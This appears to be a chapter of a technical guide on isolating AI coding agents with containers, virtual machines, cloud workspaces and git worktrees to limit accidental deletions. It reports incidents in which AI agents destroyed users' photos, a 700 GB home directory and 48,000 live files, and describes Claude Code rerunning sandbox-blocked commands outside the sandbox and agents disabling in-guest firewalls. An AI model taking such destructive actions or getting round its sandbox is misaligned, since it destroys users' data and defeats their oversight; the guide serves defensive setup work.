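A sandbox can also restrict network access. Claude Code's sandbox sends a command's connections through a proxy that checks each destination against a list. Most database clients don't support this proxy, so they can't connect even to a permitted server. This is annoying for a developer who wants the agent to query a test database, but it would also stop the agent from deleting a production database with the same client. The restriction protects less against tools that manage databases over ordinary web connections, where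 the danger depends largely on which credentials the agent can find.

### Containers

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system. The kernel applies its usual checks to a deletion, but it looks up the path among the container's files. If the agent tries to delete `/home/sam/Documents` and the container has no such folder, the command deletes nothing, whatever the permissions on the host.

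A container starts from an image, a saved set of files that includes a small operating system and any tools the developer has added. Docker, the best-known container software, leaves the image unchanged and puts a writable layer on top. When a program deletes a file that came from the image, the layer records the deletion, but the image still contains the file. Salaün describes this arrangement, which is called OverlayFS. If an agent destroys every system file in a container, the developer can therefore throw the container away and start another from the same image.

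This protection doesn't extend to a bind mount, which makes a host folder visible inside the container. Salaün describes the result as "the exact same files" under a second path. Because no layer sits between the two paths, anything the agent deletes there is also deleted from the host.

In a standard Docker installation on Linux, a container's administrator has the host administrator's file permissions, so an agent running as administrator can delete files in a bind mount that the developer's own account couldn't. A "rootless" container avoids this by mapping its administrator to an ordinary account on the host. The container in *Steerability via constraints* is rootless, keeps its own file system read-only and gives the agent no administrative powers. The researchers still consider it weaker than a virtual machine and use it only for work that needs the graphics card.

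On a Mac, Docker has to run containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the macOS kernel. This doesn't make a bind mount any safer, because the mount still gives the container access to the real files on the Mac.

### A typical dev container

A dev container is a container that a developer uses as the whole programming environment. The editor's window stays on the host, but the terminal, the programming tools and the agent run inside the container. With Claude Code, the container therefore isolates the file tools, hooks and locally run tool servers as well as the shell.

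The project describes the container in a file named `devcontainer.json`, usually in a folder called `.devcontainer`. This shortened example follows the pattern of the one in Anthropic's *Development containers*:

```json
{
  "build": { "dockerfile": "Dockerfile" },
  "remoteUser": "node",
  "workspaceFolder": "/workspace",
  "workspaceMount": "source=${localWorkspaceFolder},target=/workspace,type=bind",
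  "mounts": [
    "source=claude-code-config,target=/home/node/.claude,type=volume"
  ],
  "runArgs": ["--cap-add=NET_ADMIN", "--cap-add=NET_RAW"],
  "postStartCommand": "sudo /usr/local/bin/init-firewall.sh"
}
```

The `build` line points to a Dockerfile, which specifies the image's operating system and the tools to install, including the agent. `remoteUser` selects an ordinary account called `node`. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code can run without approval prompts only from a non-administrator account like this one.

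`workspaceMount` is the most important line for anyone worried about deletions because it bind-mounts the host's project folder at `/workspace`. The entry under `mounts` creates a volume, a storage area that Docker manages separately from the container, for Claude Code's login and settings. This saves the developer from having to sign in again every time they rebuild the container.

The last two entries concern the network. When the container starts, a script sets up a firewall that blocks outgoing connections except to listed destinations. `runArgs` gives the container the extra network permissions this requires.

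*Claude Code in a devcontainer* describes a dev container that the security company Trail of Bits publishes for auditing other people's code. It turns approval prompts off automatically because, in the company's words, "the container itself is the sandbox." Unlike Anthropic's example, it leaves outgoing connections open unless the user adds firewall rules. It also lets the agent's account become administrator inside the container without a password, so the agent can easily install tools but could also change any firewall rules set there. Such rules will stop an accidental connection, but they don't meet the stricter standard of holding whatever the model decides.

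### What a deletion does inside it

Suppose the agent runs the December command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, in `/workspace`. The first three targets are in the bind-mounted project, so the command deletes those folders from the host, as the user presumably wanted. But `~/` now refers to `/home/node/`, which contains none of the developer's documents. The project isn't there either, because it is at `/workspace`. In this respect the dev container is safer than a process sandbox that leaves the project inside the real home folder.

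If a command erases `/home/node/`, a rebuild restores the original files from the image, except those in the volume at `/home/node/.claude`. The command empties that volume too, and a rebuild leaves it empty, so the developer has to sign in again and loses the saved sessions. *Secure & Dangerous Claude Code + VS Code setup* (Warski, 2026) describes a set-up where the container's entire home folder is a volume, so a rebuild alone would not restore it. Warski's personal instructions for Claude would survive because they are stored on the host and mounted read-only in the container.

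A dev container does not protect the mounted project from deletion. If the agent runs `rm -rf /workspace`, the source files, uncommitted work and `.git` folder immediately disappear from the host too. Only the empty workspace folder remains, because the kernel won't remove a mount point. `git reset --hard` is just as destructive as it would be outside the container. Anthropic warns that Claude can modify any file in the mounted project when permission prompts are off, so a developer using a dev container still needs another copy of the project.

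A container would also have limited the damage in other publicly reported cases. Codex could not have deleted personal photographs from another drive if nobody had mounted that drive in the container. Mike Wolak's `rm -rf` from the root of the file system would have erased only the container's replaceable files and the mounted project.

### Giving the agent the project in a safer way

The bind mount is popular because the agent's edits show up in the developer's editor immediately, and the agent already has the files that git ignores, such as local settings. For more protection, a developer can mount the folder read-only or give the agent a fresh clone of the remote repository.

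| Project in the container | Effect of `rm -rf` on it | How edits reach the developer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Bind mount | Deletes the host's files | Immediately |
| Read-only mount | Fails | The agent can't make any |
| Fresh clone | Deletes only the clone | Someone has to push or copy them |

A read-only mount suits files the agent needs to read but not change, such as a second project, a folder of documents or a sample data set. Trail of Bits mounts the developer's git settings and the `.devcontainer` folder this way. The settings in that folder determine what the next container can reach. If an agent could edit them, it could add a mount, perhaps just to fix a missing file, and the next rebuild would give the container wider access that the developer hadn't chosen.

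A fresh clone completely protects the developer's everyday copy, as long as nobody also mounts that copy in the container. For work on several related repositories, Trail of Bits suggests making a new folder, starting the container there and cloning the repositories from inside the container. If the agent ruins a clone, the developer can clone that repository again.

The clone contains only what someone has pushed, so it lacks the developer's uncommitted changes and ignored files. This protects them from the agent, but the project may not run until the developer supplies the missing settings. The agent's new work also exists only in the clone until someone pushes it or copies it out. If the clone is in the container's writable layer, a rebuild deletes it. Putting the clone in a volume prevents that, though the agent can still delete it there. Pushing regularly is safer, but either the developer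 has to do it or the agent needs a credential for the remote repository.

According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes automatically stops filtering dangerous commands when it runs them in a container, unless the container has a bind mount from the host. Other harnesses could copy this rule, because the damage from a command like `rm -rf` can depend entirely on whether a mount exposes host files to it.

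### Configuration mistakes to avoid

**Mounting the whole home folder** restores most of the access that the container took away. Developers may be tempted to do it when the agent keeps asking for files that the container doesn't have. Trail of Bits warns against mounting `$HOME` and other large folders, since everything in them is writable by default. It recommends passing files in through a small "drop folder" and making anything the agent doesn't need to change read-only. The same advice applies to a sandbox's list of writable folders. If a tool needs to write to `~/.kube`, the developer should add that folder rather than all of `~`.

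**Sharing the Docker socket.** Programs control Docker by sending requests to a special file, `/var/run/docker.sock`. Some developers mount this file in their dev container so that the agent can start databases and other services. In *Running Claude Code in YOLO Mode Without the Anxiety*, an engineering manager does this for Postgres, Redis and Kafka, and concedes that "It's not perfect isolation." This understates the risk, because an agent that can reach the socket can have Docker create a new container with access to any host folder. Anthropic therefore treats access to the socket as effectively access to the host.

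An agent could also accidentally delete the host's containers and volumes, perhaps including an unrelated project's database, by running Docker's clean-up commands to free disk space. A better arrangement is to list services such as the project's own database in a Docker Compose file and start them from the host, so the agent can use them without controlling Docker. The same post rejects running a second copy of Docker inside the container because it could be slow. That copy also needs extra privileges, so some developers put it in a virtual machine.

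**Mounting folders of keys.** Mounting `~/.ssh` or the folders where cloud tools store their logins lets the agent act on other computers, which no local sandbox protects. Mounting them read-only doesn't help, because the agent only has to read a key to use it. Anthropic advises against mounting these folders and prefers tokens that expire soon or work for only one repository. An editor may also give the container access to the developer's keys through a helper program called `ssh-agent`, even when the folder isn't mounted. Warski blocks this by setting the variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` to an empty value in the container.

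**Rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox.** When a command fails in Claude Code's shell sandbox, Claude may retry it without the sandbox. This is sometimes justified, as when `git merge` fails because it has to replace a protected settings file. The user normally gets a prompt before the retry, but the command runs without one if they have turned prompts off or if it matches one of their "always allow" rules. Users who skip prompts depend most on the sandbox, but without further configuration, Claude can bypass it without asking them.

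Strict sandbox mode, which sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, prevents Claude Code from running commands outside the sandbox. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a guide from the software company makandra, strongly recommends it. The developer can read the occasional blocked command and then run it personally. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs without one by default, as it does on Windows unless the user runs it inside WSL2, Windows's Linux environment. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it stop instead.

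Strict mode still exempts commands that the developer lists under `excludedCommands`. Developers often list Docker commands there because Docker doesn't work in the sandbox. Anthropic suggests narrow entries, such as `docker compose *` instead of `docker *`. Even the narrow version needs care, because the Compose file that tells Docker what to do is usually in the project, where the agent can edit it.

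A developer can check the sandbox's write restrictions by asking the agent to create an empty file in the home folder with `touch ~/sandbox-probe`. In Claude Code's sandbox, this should fail unless the developer has made the home folder writable. The agent has to run the command itself, because commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

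## Disposable virtual machines and separate computers

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, whereas containers and process sandboxes rely on the host's kernel to stop a bad command. The virtual machine is called the guest, and a program on the host called a hypervisor supplies its memory, disk and processor time. A developer can also run the agent on a separate computer, either a spare one or one rented in the cloud. Any of these can keep `rm -rf ~/` away from the developer's real home directory, and some are easy to throw away and rebuild.

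### What a separate kernel adds

When an agent in a container runs `rm`, the host's kernel deletes the file. In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel does this, and it normally has access only to a virtual disk, which is usually one large file on the host. Deleting a folder in the guest changes only that file, so even running `rm` as administrator on the guest's entire file system ruins only the guest.

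A program would normally need a flaw in the hypervisor to escape a virtual machine, and the hypervisor exposes much less to attack than the host's kernel does. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) relies on this argument but notes that it's hard to show that a virtual machine is safer than every sandbox that shares the host's kernel, such as Seatbelt on the Mac.

Full virtual machines simulate a lot of hardware, which uses memory and slows startup. A microVM leaves most of that hardware out. Amazon built Firecracker, a well-known microVM system, to run many customers' code on shared servers. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Firecracker simulates only a network connection, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. *Firecracker* (2020) reports a startup time of about 100 milliseconds and a memory overhead of about 3 MB, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, which can simulate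 a full computer. Brooker (2020), who worked on Firecracker, describes the traditional choice as between secure but heavy virtual machines and light but less secure containers.

These figures don't include the memory that the guest's programs use. A coding agent needs an operating system, compilers and perhaps a database, so its microVM will use much more than 3 MB of memory.

### Strength and disposability

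An environment is disposable if the developer can return it to a clean state at any time. People often confuse this with having a strong boundary, which is one that is hard for a program to get past.

An ordinary container can be disposable. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat product in containers on its own servers, and each container's files last for only one session. Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in microVMs, have a stronger boundary but keep their contents by default. According to Docker's *Architecture*, installed packages, containers and files inside a sandbox remain until the user deletes it with `sbx rm`. If an agent breaks the compiler, restarting the sandbox will not repair it.

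Disposability also depends on the developer's habits. After three months of work, a virtual machine may contain unpushed commits, hand-edited settings and a carefully prepared test database. The developer is then reluctant to delete it, even though doing so still takes only one command.

### Why the mount matters more than the kernel

A developer can share a host folder with a virtual machine, much like a bind mount in a container. When the agent deletes a file there, the guest's kernel passes the request to a program on the host, which deletes the file. The shared folder is working as intended, so this can happen without a flaw in the hypervisor.

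*Sandbox Backends* documents a tool that can run an agent in bubblewrap, a container or a virtual machine. It lists the project folder as writable in all three, so `rm -rf` on the project does the same damage in the virtual machine as in bubblewrap, even though the virtual machine has a separate kernel. A container without the home folder protects against a mistaken `rm -rf ~/` about as well as a virtual machine without it because, as workmux's *Alternatives* points out, unmounted host files do not exist inside either.

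In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database, Cowork deleted a folder containing about 15 years of family photos. Futurism quotes Claude's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. Cowork's virtual machine has access to the folder the user selects. The photos were probably in that folder, so Claude could delete them without escaping the virtual machine. Apple's support staff helped Davidov recover the photos through iCloud.

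Cowork can also mount a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them. This should block `rm -rf`, although an agent could still destroy a photo by overwriting it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that in Cowork's newer design, Claude reads and writes files in connected folders on the host, under Cowork's permission rules, while shell commands still run in the virtual machine. Anthropic had found that when everything ran in the virtual machine, Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start.

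The kernel boundary matters more when a program is hostile, because malware hidden in a software package might exploit flaws in the kernel, which a mistaken `rm` wouldn't do. Capable agents have also occasionally escaped sandboxes, so the concern extends to people who don't run suspicious code.

A writable mount weakens the boundary even against malware. A program in the guest can change the project's build files or git hooks, which run on the host when the developer next builds or commits. Docker's *Isolation layers* advises users to review changed files as they would a contribution from a stranger, and to check the hooks separately because `git diff` doesn't show them.

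### KVM-Agent

KVM-Agent avoids the mount problem by sharing no host folders. Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, published in November, presents it as a free set of tools for running agents in virtual machines on Linux. KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that supports virtual machines. The process works like this:

1. A setup script checks that its copy of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, is genuine. It then creates a virtual machine and installs a desktop, programming tools and several agents, including Codex and Claude Code.
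2. The user reserves the virtual machine for one project. The software doesn't enforce this, so a user could still put five projects in it and lose all five.
3. The agent gets an account that can act as administrator without a password. It can install a compiler or repair a broken package without waiting for the user.
4. The host shares no folders, Docker socket or physical devices with the guest. The agent has to get the project some other way, typically by cloning it from GitHub.
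5. The host keeps a separate recovery key for each virtual machine, which the user can use to log in. The agent can't delete this key, although as administrator it could break the login service in the guest.
6. Before replacing the virtual machine, the user reviews the results and exports anything worth keeping. The user can then delete the machine and create a new one.

The new machine will differ from the old one because some installers download the current version. This rarely matters for recovery, but it could frustrate a developer whose project needs an older version of a tool.

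If the agent ran the December 2025 command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, in this virtual machine, the host would lose nothing. But the project is probably in the guest's home folder, so the command would delete it, including any work that nobody has pushed or exported. In the earlier dev container, deleting `~/` would spare the project, but `rm -rf /workspace` would delete the developer's own copy. KVM-Agent therefore protects the developer's copy better but may leave the agent's latest work more exposed.

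Nagashima compares virtual machines with the main alternatives on Linux:

| Option | Boundary | What the agent can administer | Main drawbacks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Separate computer | Separate hardware | The whole computer | Ties up a machine; recovery has to come from outside it |
| Separate Linux account | File permissions, shared kernel | Only its own account | Can read any file open to other accounts; a person has to make system changes |
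| Docker or Podman container | Restricted view of the system, shared kernel | Whatever the configuration allows | Mounts, sockets and extra privileges can expose the host |
| Virtual machine | Separate kernel and virtual hardware | The whole guest | Start-up time, memory and upkeep |

Nagashima warns that this isn't a security ranking, because the strength of the boundary differs from the agent's freedom inside it. A developer can give an agent full administrator rights inside a virtual machine without giving it any rights over the host, whereas the same rights would remove the boundary if the agent were isolated only by a separate Linux account.

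### What KVM-Agent leaves exposed

The project itself is the main thing at risk, and Nagashima treats backups and version control as separate requirements. The agent can also use any tokens in the virtual machine to change or delete things outside it, and deleting the virtual machine doesn't revoke a stolen token.

By default, the guest has internet access, but its firewall blocks connections to other devices on the local network. This would stop an agent from accidentally wiping a shared office drive. However, the firewall runs inside the guest, so the agent can turn it off, as it can in the Trail of Bits dev container. A rule that is harder to disable has to run on the host or elsewhere on the network.

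The virtual disk takes up more space on the host as the guest writes to it, so an agent that generates enough files can fill the host's disk. The agent can also erase or alter the guest's logs, which may leave the developer unable to work out what happened after a loss. Nagashima also lists two other risks, which are flaws in the virtualization software and the clipboard that the guest shares with the host.

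Nagashima leaves tests of KVM-Agent's speed, the effort of setup and recovery, and its controls under a fully compromised guest to future work. Nagashima cites a study in which KVM reached 95.9% of a physical machine's performance when compiling the Linux kernel, and another that found 6% overhead on a set of computing benchmarks, but neither tested KVM-Agent. Nagashima, who developed the tool, reports that a small team has used it for four projects and found the upkeep manageable.

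The lack of measurements isn't a serious problem for accidental deletion, because the guest by design has no ordinary route to the host's files. It is much less certain how often developers remember to export their results.

### Mounting the current folder automatically

With SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Macs, the developer instead opens a folder in the terminal and types `sidekernel`, which starts a fresh microVM with that folder mounted. Prasakis designed it around complaints from a user survey, one of which was that sharing files with a sandbox is difficult. The agent can "destroy anything in the mounted directory", but Prasakis accepts this risk because Claude Code already works in the current folder on the host, so the automatic mount matches what users expect.

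SideKernel gives the agent access to the directory where the developer runs the command. This makes it easy to use, but how much it protects depends on the directory. An agent started in `~/projects/shop` can access one project, while an agent started in `~` can access the entire home directory, where the microVM does very little to prevent an accidental deletion. A safer version could refuse to start in `~`, or at least ask for confirmation first.

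A proxy on the host keeps Claude's login out of the microVM. The agent can use a file from outside the current folder only if the user approves a request on the host. SideKernel creates a new microVM at every start, but the `save` command carries installed packages and changed settings over to later ones, so developers don't have to set everything up again. If someone saves a broken configuration, later microVMs will be broken too. SideKernel has not had a formal security review. Because the guest runs Linux, the agent can't test native Mac apps.

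Docker Sandboxes can run with or without a mounted folder, but the commands are easy to mix up. If the user doesn't give a path, `sbx run claude` mounts the current folder, while `sbx create claude` mounts nothing.

A mounted project also keeps the same full path as on the host, so the developer can find the files named in error messages. If Sam's project is at `/Users/sam/shop`, running `rm -rf ~/` in the sandbox would miss it, because `~` refers to the guest's own home folder. But `rm -rf /Users/sam`, which resembles the command that deleted most of Matt Shumer's files, would delete the real project, though not Sam's other files.

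With the `--clone` option, Docker mounts the repository read-only and gives the agent a private clone inside the microVM. Unlike a clone from GitHub, this one can include commits that the developer hasn't pushed, and the agent can read ignored files, such as local settings, from the read-only mount. The agent can also read passwords there, but it can't delete anything in the host's copy, even as administrator.

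When a developer uses `--clone` to protect their own files, the agent's work stays in the microVM until someone retrieves it. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes how the developer can fetch the agent's commits while the sandbox is running, or have the agent push them to a remote. The developer can easily lose work by running `sbx rm`, which deletes any commits that nobody has retrieved, along with uncommitted changes, which Git doesn't fetch.

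Docker Sandboxes also largely solve the Docker socket problem. Each microVM runs its own copy of Docker, so the agent's clean-up commands can delete only the containers and volumes in that microVM. MCP servers that the user has registered to run locally are an exception. They run on the host, and any containers they start use the host's Docker.

### Cloud workspaces

In a cloud workspace, the agent runs in a virtual machine on a provider's hardware. Anthropic offers this for Claude Code. A session usually works on a repository from GitHub, although a developer can also upload a local one from the command line. Either way, the laptop's disk isn't mounted, so `rm -rf ~/` deletes only files on the virtual machine.

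Anthropic's cloud sessions suit developers who don't want to maintain virtual machines themselves. Each session works from a fresh clone, so developers have to supply any settings files that Git ignores and retrieve the finished work. Anthropic keeps the GitHub token outside the cloud machine and gives the session narrower credentials, but the agent still needs some access to the remote repository, which is often the most important copy of a project.

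Nagashima objects to cloud workspaces because they can tie users to one provider and give them less control over their data. KVM-Agent can run several agents, and it can use a model on the user's own hardware if that hardware is powerful enough. Nagashima's objection may not matter much to someone who already sends their code to a model provider and keeps it on GitHub. It matters more to a research group with its own computers and little money.

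### A spare computer

An old laptop or a small desktop can serve as the agent's own machine. The agent has no hypervisor to escape from, runs programs at full speed, and can use the hardware directly. Nagashima considers this a credible choice for anyone with spare hardware.

A separate computer is harder to reset than a virtual machine. If the agent destroys the operating system, the developer has to reinstall it from a USB stick or over the network and set up the tools again. Giving every project its own physical computer would also be expensive, whereas several virtual machines can share one.

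Physical separation does not restrict network access. If the spare laptop is signed in to the same cloud storage as the main computer, deleting a synced folder on one can delete it on both. The agent's machine therefore needs its own accounts, or at least should not sync any folders that the developer cares about.

Nagashima's team combines the two approaches by running three virtual machines on older laboratory computers. An agent in the main virtual machine has administrator rights there and on the other two, where it can send builds and tests. A mistake by that agent could damage all three, so Nagashima recommends using the group for a single project.

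### The 700 GB home directory

In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700 GB home directory while Claude was testing a script meant to prevent such deletions (Guillemot, 2026, *Bad news*).

Guillemot's agents kept filling the disk with files in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary data. He asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which the system would later delete. Fable pointed out that an agent might stay open for a week and lose files it was still using, and wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot said the script felt over-complicated. Fable then began critiquing its own design without being asked.

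During the review, Anthropic's safety classifier switched the session's model twice, first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that `/tmp` might contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, and that a careless clean-up could follow the link and delete data elsewhere. It wrote a delete script that was meant to block deletions outside `/tmp`, then tested the script by trying to delete the home directory with it.

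In Guillemot's account, the script didn't work and the home directory was gone. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* blames a "variable collision" in its headline. The retelling in 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект Claude випадково знищив 700 гігабайтів даних на ПК розробника* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, explains that the test correctly treated the home directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up afterwards used the same variable. A simplified version of this mistake, which is not the actual script, might look like this:

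```bash
target="$HOME"
safe_delete "$target"   # the test: this should refuse
rm -rf "$target"        # the clean-up: meant for a temporary folder
```

If this is right, the safeguard may have worked, and an ordinary `rm` may have done the damage a moment later. Both news reports speculate that the switch to Opus 4.8 may have contributed, but GPT-5.6 deleted home directories the same summer through a similar confusion over `$HOME`.

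The agent, the script and the 700 GB of files were all on the same machine, and the agent's commands could delete everything in the home directory. Guillemot called the project a sandbox, but the project itself was being tested, so it couldn't also protect him from the test. It is safer to test a new safeguard on a machine that holds only files the developer can afford to lose.

Claude could have run the same test in a disposable virtual machine without the developer's home directory mounted. `$HOME` would have referred to the guest's home folder, and the failure would have exposed the mistake with the loss of only a few replaceable files. But Guillemot would have needed to run the agent in the virtual machine from the start. He had asked for help with temporary files, and the dangerous test came out of a review that the agent started itself. A developer who uses a virtual machine only for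 risky jobs would probably not have used it for this task.

A virtual machine wouldn't have made the finished script safe either, because Guillemot wanted to clean up his real `/tmp`, which might contain links that the guest's `/tmp` doesn't. But if each agent had worked in its own disposable machine, its temporary files would have disappeared with the machine, and he might not have needed the script.

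Guillemot recovered much of what he had lost. Many files were on GitHub, and Codex reconstructed others from fragments in places such as git data and session logs. The files he had wanted to delete from `/tmp` survived. According to 24 Канал, he had not been making daily backups. He had used this development environment for many years, and if it had been a single virtual machine, the same test could have destroyed it just as thoroughly.

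## Git worktrees and other separate working copies

A developer can give each agent its own copy of a project without setting up a container or a virtual machine. Developers usually do this with a git worktree, an additional folder of checked-out files attached to the same repository, but they can also use a clone, which is a complete second repository. Both keep many ordinary git accidents away from the files the developer is editing, but they don't isolate the agent, because it still runs with all of the developer's permissions.

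### What a worktree contains

The Git manual defines a worktree as a folder of working files and the records that distinguish it from the repository's other folders. An ordinary repository has one main worktree, the folder where the developer created or cloned it, and can have any number of linked worktrees.

Suppose Sam's project is in `/Users/sam/shop`. From there, three commands cover most of what Sam needs:

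```bash
git worktree add ../shop-agent1 -b agent1   # create a folder and a branch
git worktree list                           # show all worktrees
git worktree remove ../shop-agent1          # delete the folder
```

The first command creates `/Users/sam/shop-agent1`, starts a branch called `agent1` at Sam's current commit, and fills the folder with that commit's files. Sam can then start an agent there and merge the branch once the agent has committed its work. Removing the folder leaves the branch and its commits in place.

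Each worktree has its own files, its own HEAD (git's record of the checked-out commit or branch) and its own index (the list of what will go into the next commit). All the worktrees share the object store, where git keeps the contents of every recorded version. They also share stashes (uncommitted changes set aside with `git stash`), branches, remotes and most settings.

Git keeps the shared data in the main worktree's `.git` folder. A linked worktree instead has a small text file named `.git`, which points to a private subfolder such as `/Users/sam/shop/.git/worktrees/shop-agent1`.

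### Why developers use them with agents

Two agents working in one folder can overwrite each other's edits, and if one switches branches, the files change for the other too. In separate worktrees, each agent edits its own copy of the files. If both change the same lines, git reports a conflict when someone merges the branches, and both versions still exist.

Git has had worktrees since 2015, but GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* says they became popular only recently, as developers began running many agent sessions at once. The GitHub Copilot app now starts each session in a new worktree by default. The volume of parallel work can be very large. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026).

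Worktrees reduce the risk from deletions mainly by keeping the developer's unfinished work in a different folder from the agent's. `git reset --hard` changes files only in the worktree where it runs, and `git clean` deletes untracked files only there. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, a hard reset destroyed two days of uncommitted infrastructure work. If the agent had run the reset in its own worktree, it would have lost only its own uncommitted changes.

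A linked worktree also protects commits because it has a pointer file instead of its own `.git` folder. Another agent ran `rm -rf` from the top of a repository and destroyed 76 unpushed commits, which were stored in the `.git` folder there. In a linked worktree, the same command would delete the working files and the pointer, but the commits would survive in the main folder.

Like a fresh clone, a new worktree lacks the developer's uncommitted changes, so the agent may waste time on a bug the developer has already fixed.

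Git won't remove a worktree that contains modified or untracked files unless someone adds `--force`, which an agent can do as easily as a person. The check also skips ignored files, so an ignored local settings file or test database will be deleted with the folder without warning.

### Whether a worktree isolates an agent

Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* says that edits in one session "never touch files in another". This is true as long as every edit and command uses a path inside the worktree, but git doesn't enforce that. *How Claude Code Broke My Git Worktree*, posted in June 2026, describes Claude Code changing files outside its worktree. The post explains that git separates the working folders but not the processes or the file system. The Prompt Shelf, a blog, also warns that worktrees are not sandboxes.

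An agent in `/Users/sam/shop-agent1` can run `rm -rf ../shop`, which would delete Sam's unfinished work and the shared repository. The other worktrees would keep their files but lose their history. Running `rm -rf ~/` would delete every worktree and the rest of Sam's home directory.

An agent can end up in the wrong folder during ordinary work. Logs and configuration files often contain the main folder's full path, and an agent that copies a path from one of them will edit Sam's file instead of its own. Claude Code keeps the worktrees it creates in `.claude/worktrees/`, inside the project, so a relative path that goes up three levels leads to the main folder.

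Some git commands can destroy shared data even when an agent runs them inside its own worktree. All the worktrees of a repository share one stash list, and `git stash pop` takes the newest entry. If one agent stashes its changes and a second agent then does the same, the first agent's next pop will restore the second's changes. `git stash clear` deletes the whole list, including anything the developer stashed. GitHub's article says worktrees carry "zero risk of stash conflicts", but that is true only if nobody stashes anything.

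Branches are somewhat safer because Git's ordinary commands won't delete one that is checked out in another worktree. An agent can still delete any other branch, and it can force-push to the shared remote as it could from the main folder.

Databases are usually outside the project folder, so creating a worktree doesn't create a separate database either. If every worktree has a copy of the same settings file, all the agents will probably connect to the same development database. One agent's tests might begin by emptying the tables that another agent, or Sam, is using.

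Docker Compose normally names a project's volumes after its folder, so `shop` and `shop-agent1` get different ones. If the agent runs `docker compose down -v`, which deletes volumes, it then loses only its own data. But if the Compose file or the `.env` file sets a fixed project name, both folders use the same volumes, and the same command deletes Sam's database.

A process sandbox can block most of these deletions, but with a worktree it must leave the repository's history exposed, because the agent has to write to the shared `.git` folder to commit. A clone has its own `.git` folder, so the agent can commit without write access to the original repository.

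### Clones and disk space

A developer can clone the project from the remote or from the folder on their own machine (a local clone). Either way, the agent gets its own object store, branches and stashes. Only a local clone includes unpushed commits.

A local clone keeps one connection to the original. Git sets the clone's default remote, `origin`, to the folder it came from, so `git push` sends commits to Sam's repository instead of GitHub. A force-push could overwrite branches there, although by default Git rejects pushes to the branch Sam has checked out. Sam can avoid this by changing the remote's address with `git remote set-url origin`.

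Suppose the project has 2 GB of history and 0.5 GB of working files, and Sam wants to run five agents. Five worktrees need 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 GB of extra space, because they share the history. Five clones from the remote need 5 × (2 + 0.5) = 12.5 GB.

Five local clones take only about 2.5 GB at first, rather than 12.5 GB, because `git clone` hard-links the object files where possible, according to Git's manual page for the command. A hard link is an additional name for the same data on the disk. `rm` removes one name, and the operating system frees the data only when no names are left. If an agent deletes its clone's history, or even the history in Sam's folder, the other clones still have theirs.

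Sam can check this by running `ls -l .git/objects/pack`. The second column shows how many names each file has, which should be six, one in the original and one in each of the five new clones.

The saving may not last, because git sometimes repacks a clone's objects into new files that aren't shared with the original. If all five clones repack everything, the extra space approaches 12.5 GB. Hard links also don't work across disks, so git makes full copies when a clone is on a different disk from the original.

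| Copy for each agent | Extra space for five agents | What the agent loses if it deletes its own folder | Developer's git data that its git commands can damage |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Worktree | 2.5 GB | Uncommitted work | Branches, stashes and the remote |
| Local clone | 2.5 GB, rising to 12.5 GB | Uncommitted work and unpushed commits | Branches in the original, by pushing |
| Clone from the remote | 12.5 GB | Uncommitted work and unpushed commits | The remote, by pushing |

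In all three cases, a command with the wrong path can still delete Sam's own folder.

Hard links also make a poor backup, because a disk fault or faulty program that damages the data damages every clone that shares it. For backups, the manual suggests the `--no-hardlinks` option, which makes real copies. It warns more strongly about `--shared`, which creates a clone with no objects of its own. Deleting a branch in the original can eventually remove objects the clone needs, and deleting the original's `.git` folder would ruin the clone at once.

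For most projects, a few extra gigabytes hardly matter, and a clone is the better choice for an agent that runs without prompts. The developer has to fetch the agent's commits before merging them, which takes one more command than merging a worktree's branch. Space matters much more in a very large repository. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's figures of almost 100 GB of history for the main branch alone and over 25 GB for a compressed working copy. Five worktrees would therefore need at least 125 GB, and five full clones about 625 GB. Anthropic has since replaced git with its own system.

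### The 48,000-file deletion

In September 2026, a Windows developer lost about 48,000 files when Claude Code deleted a test copy of a project, because the copy still contained links to the original. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the developer described the loss in a Reddit post that has since been deleted. The details come from news reports, and nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

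InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a developer who was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. The developer told Claude to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the working files alone. Claude completed ten of eleven tasks without trouble. The last was to rebuild a test copy called the "mirror".

The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`, both paths lead to the same files, so deleting a file through one path removes it from the other. The news reports don't explain why the mirror used junctions, but one common reason is to avoid duplicating large amounts of data.

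According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so Claude wrote another one to delete the old copy. The new script treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files in the locations they pointed to, rather than removing the junctions themselves. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer identified the other 48,218 as files from the live project.

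The deletion took 103 seconds. The script had already finished when Claude told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

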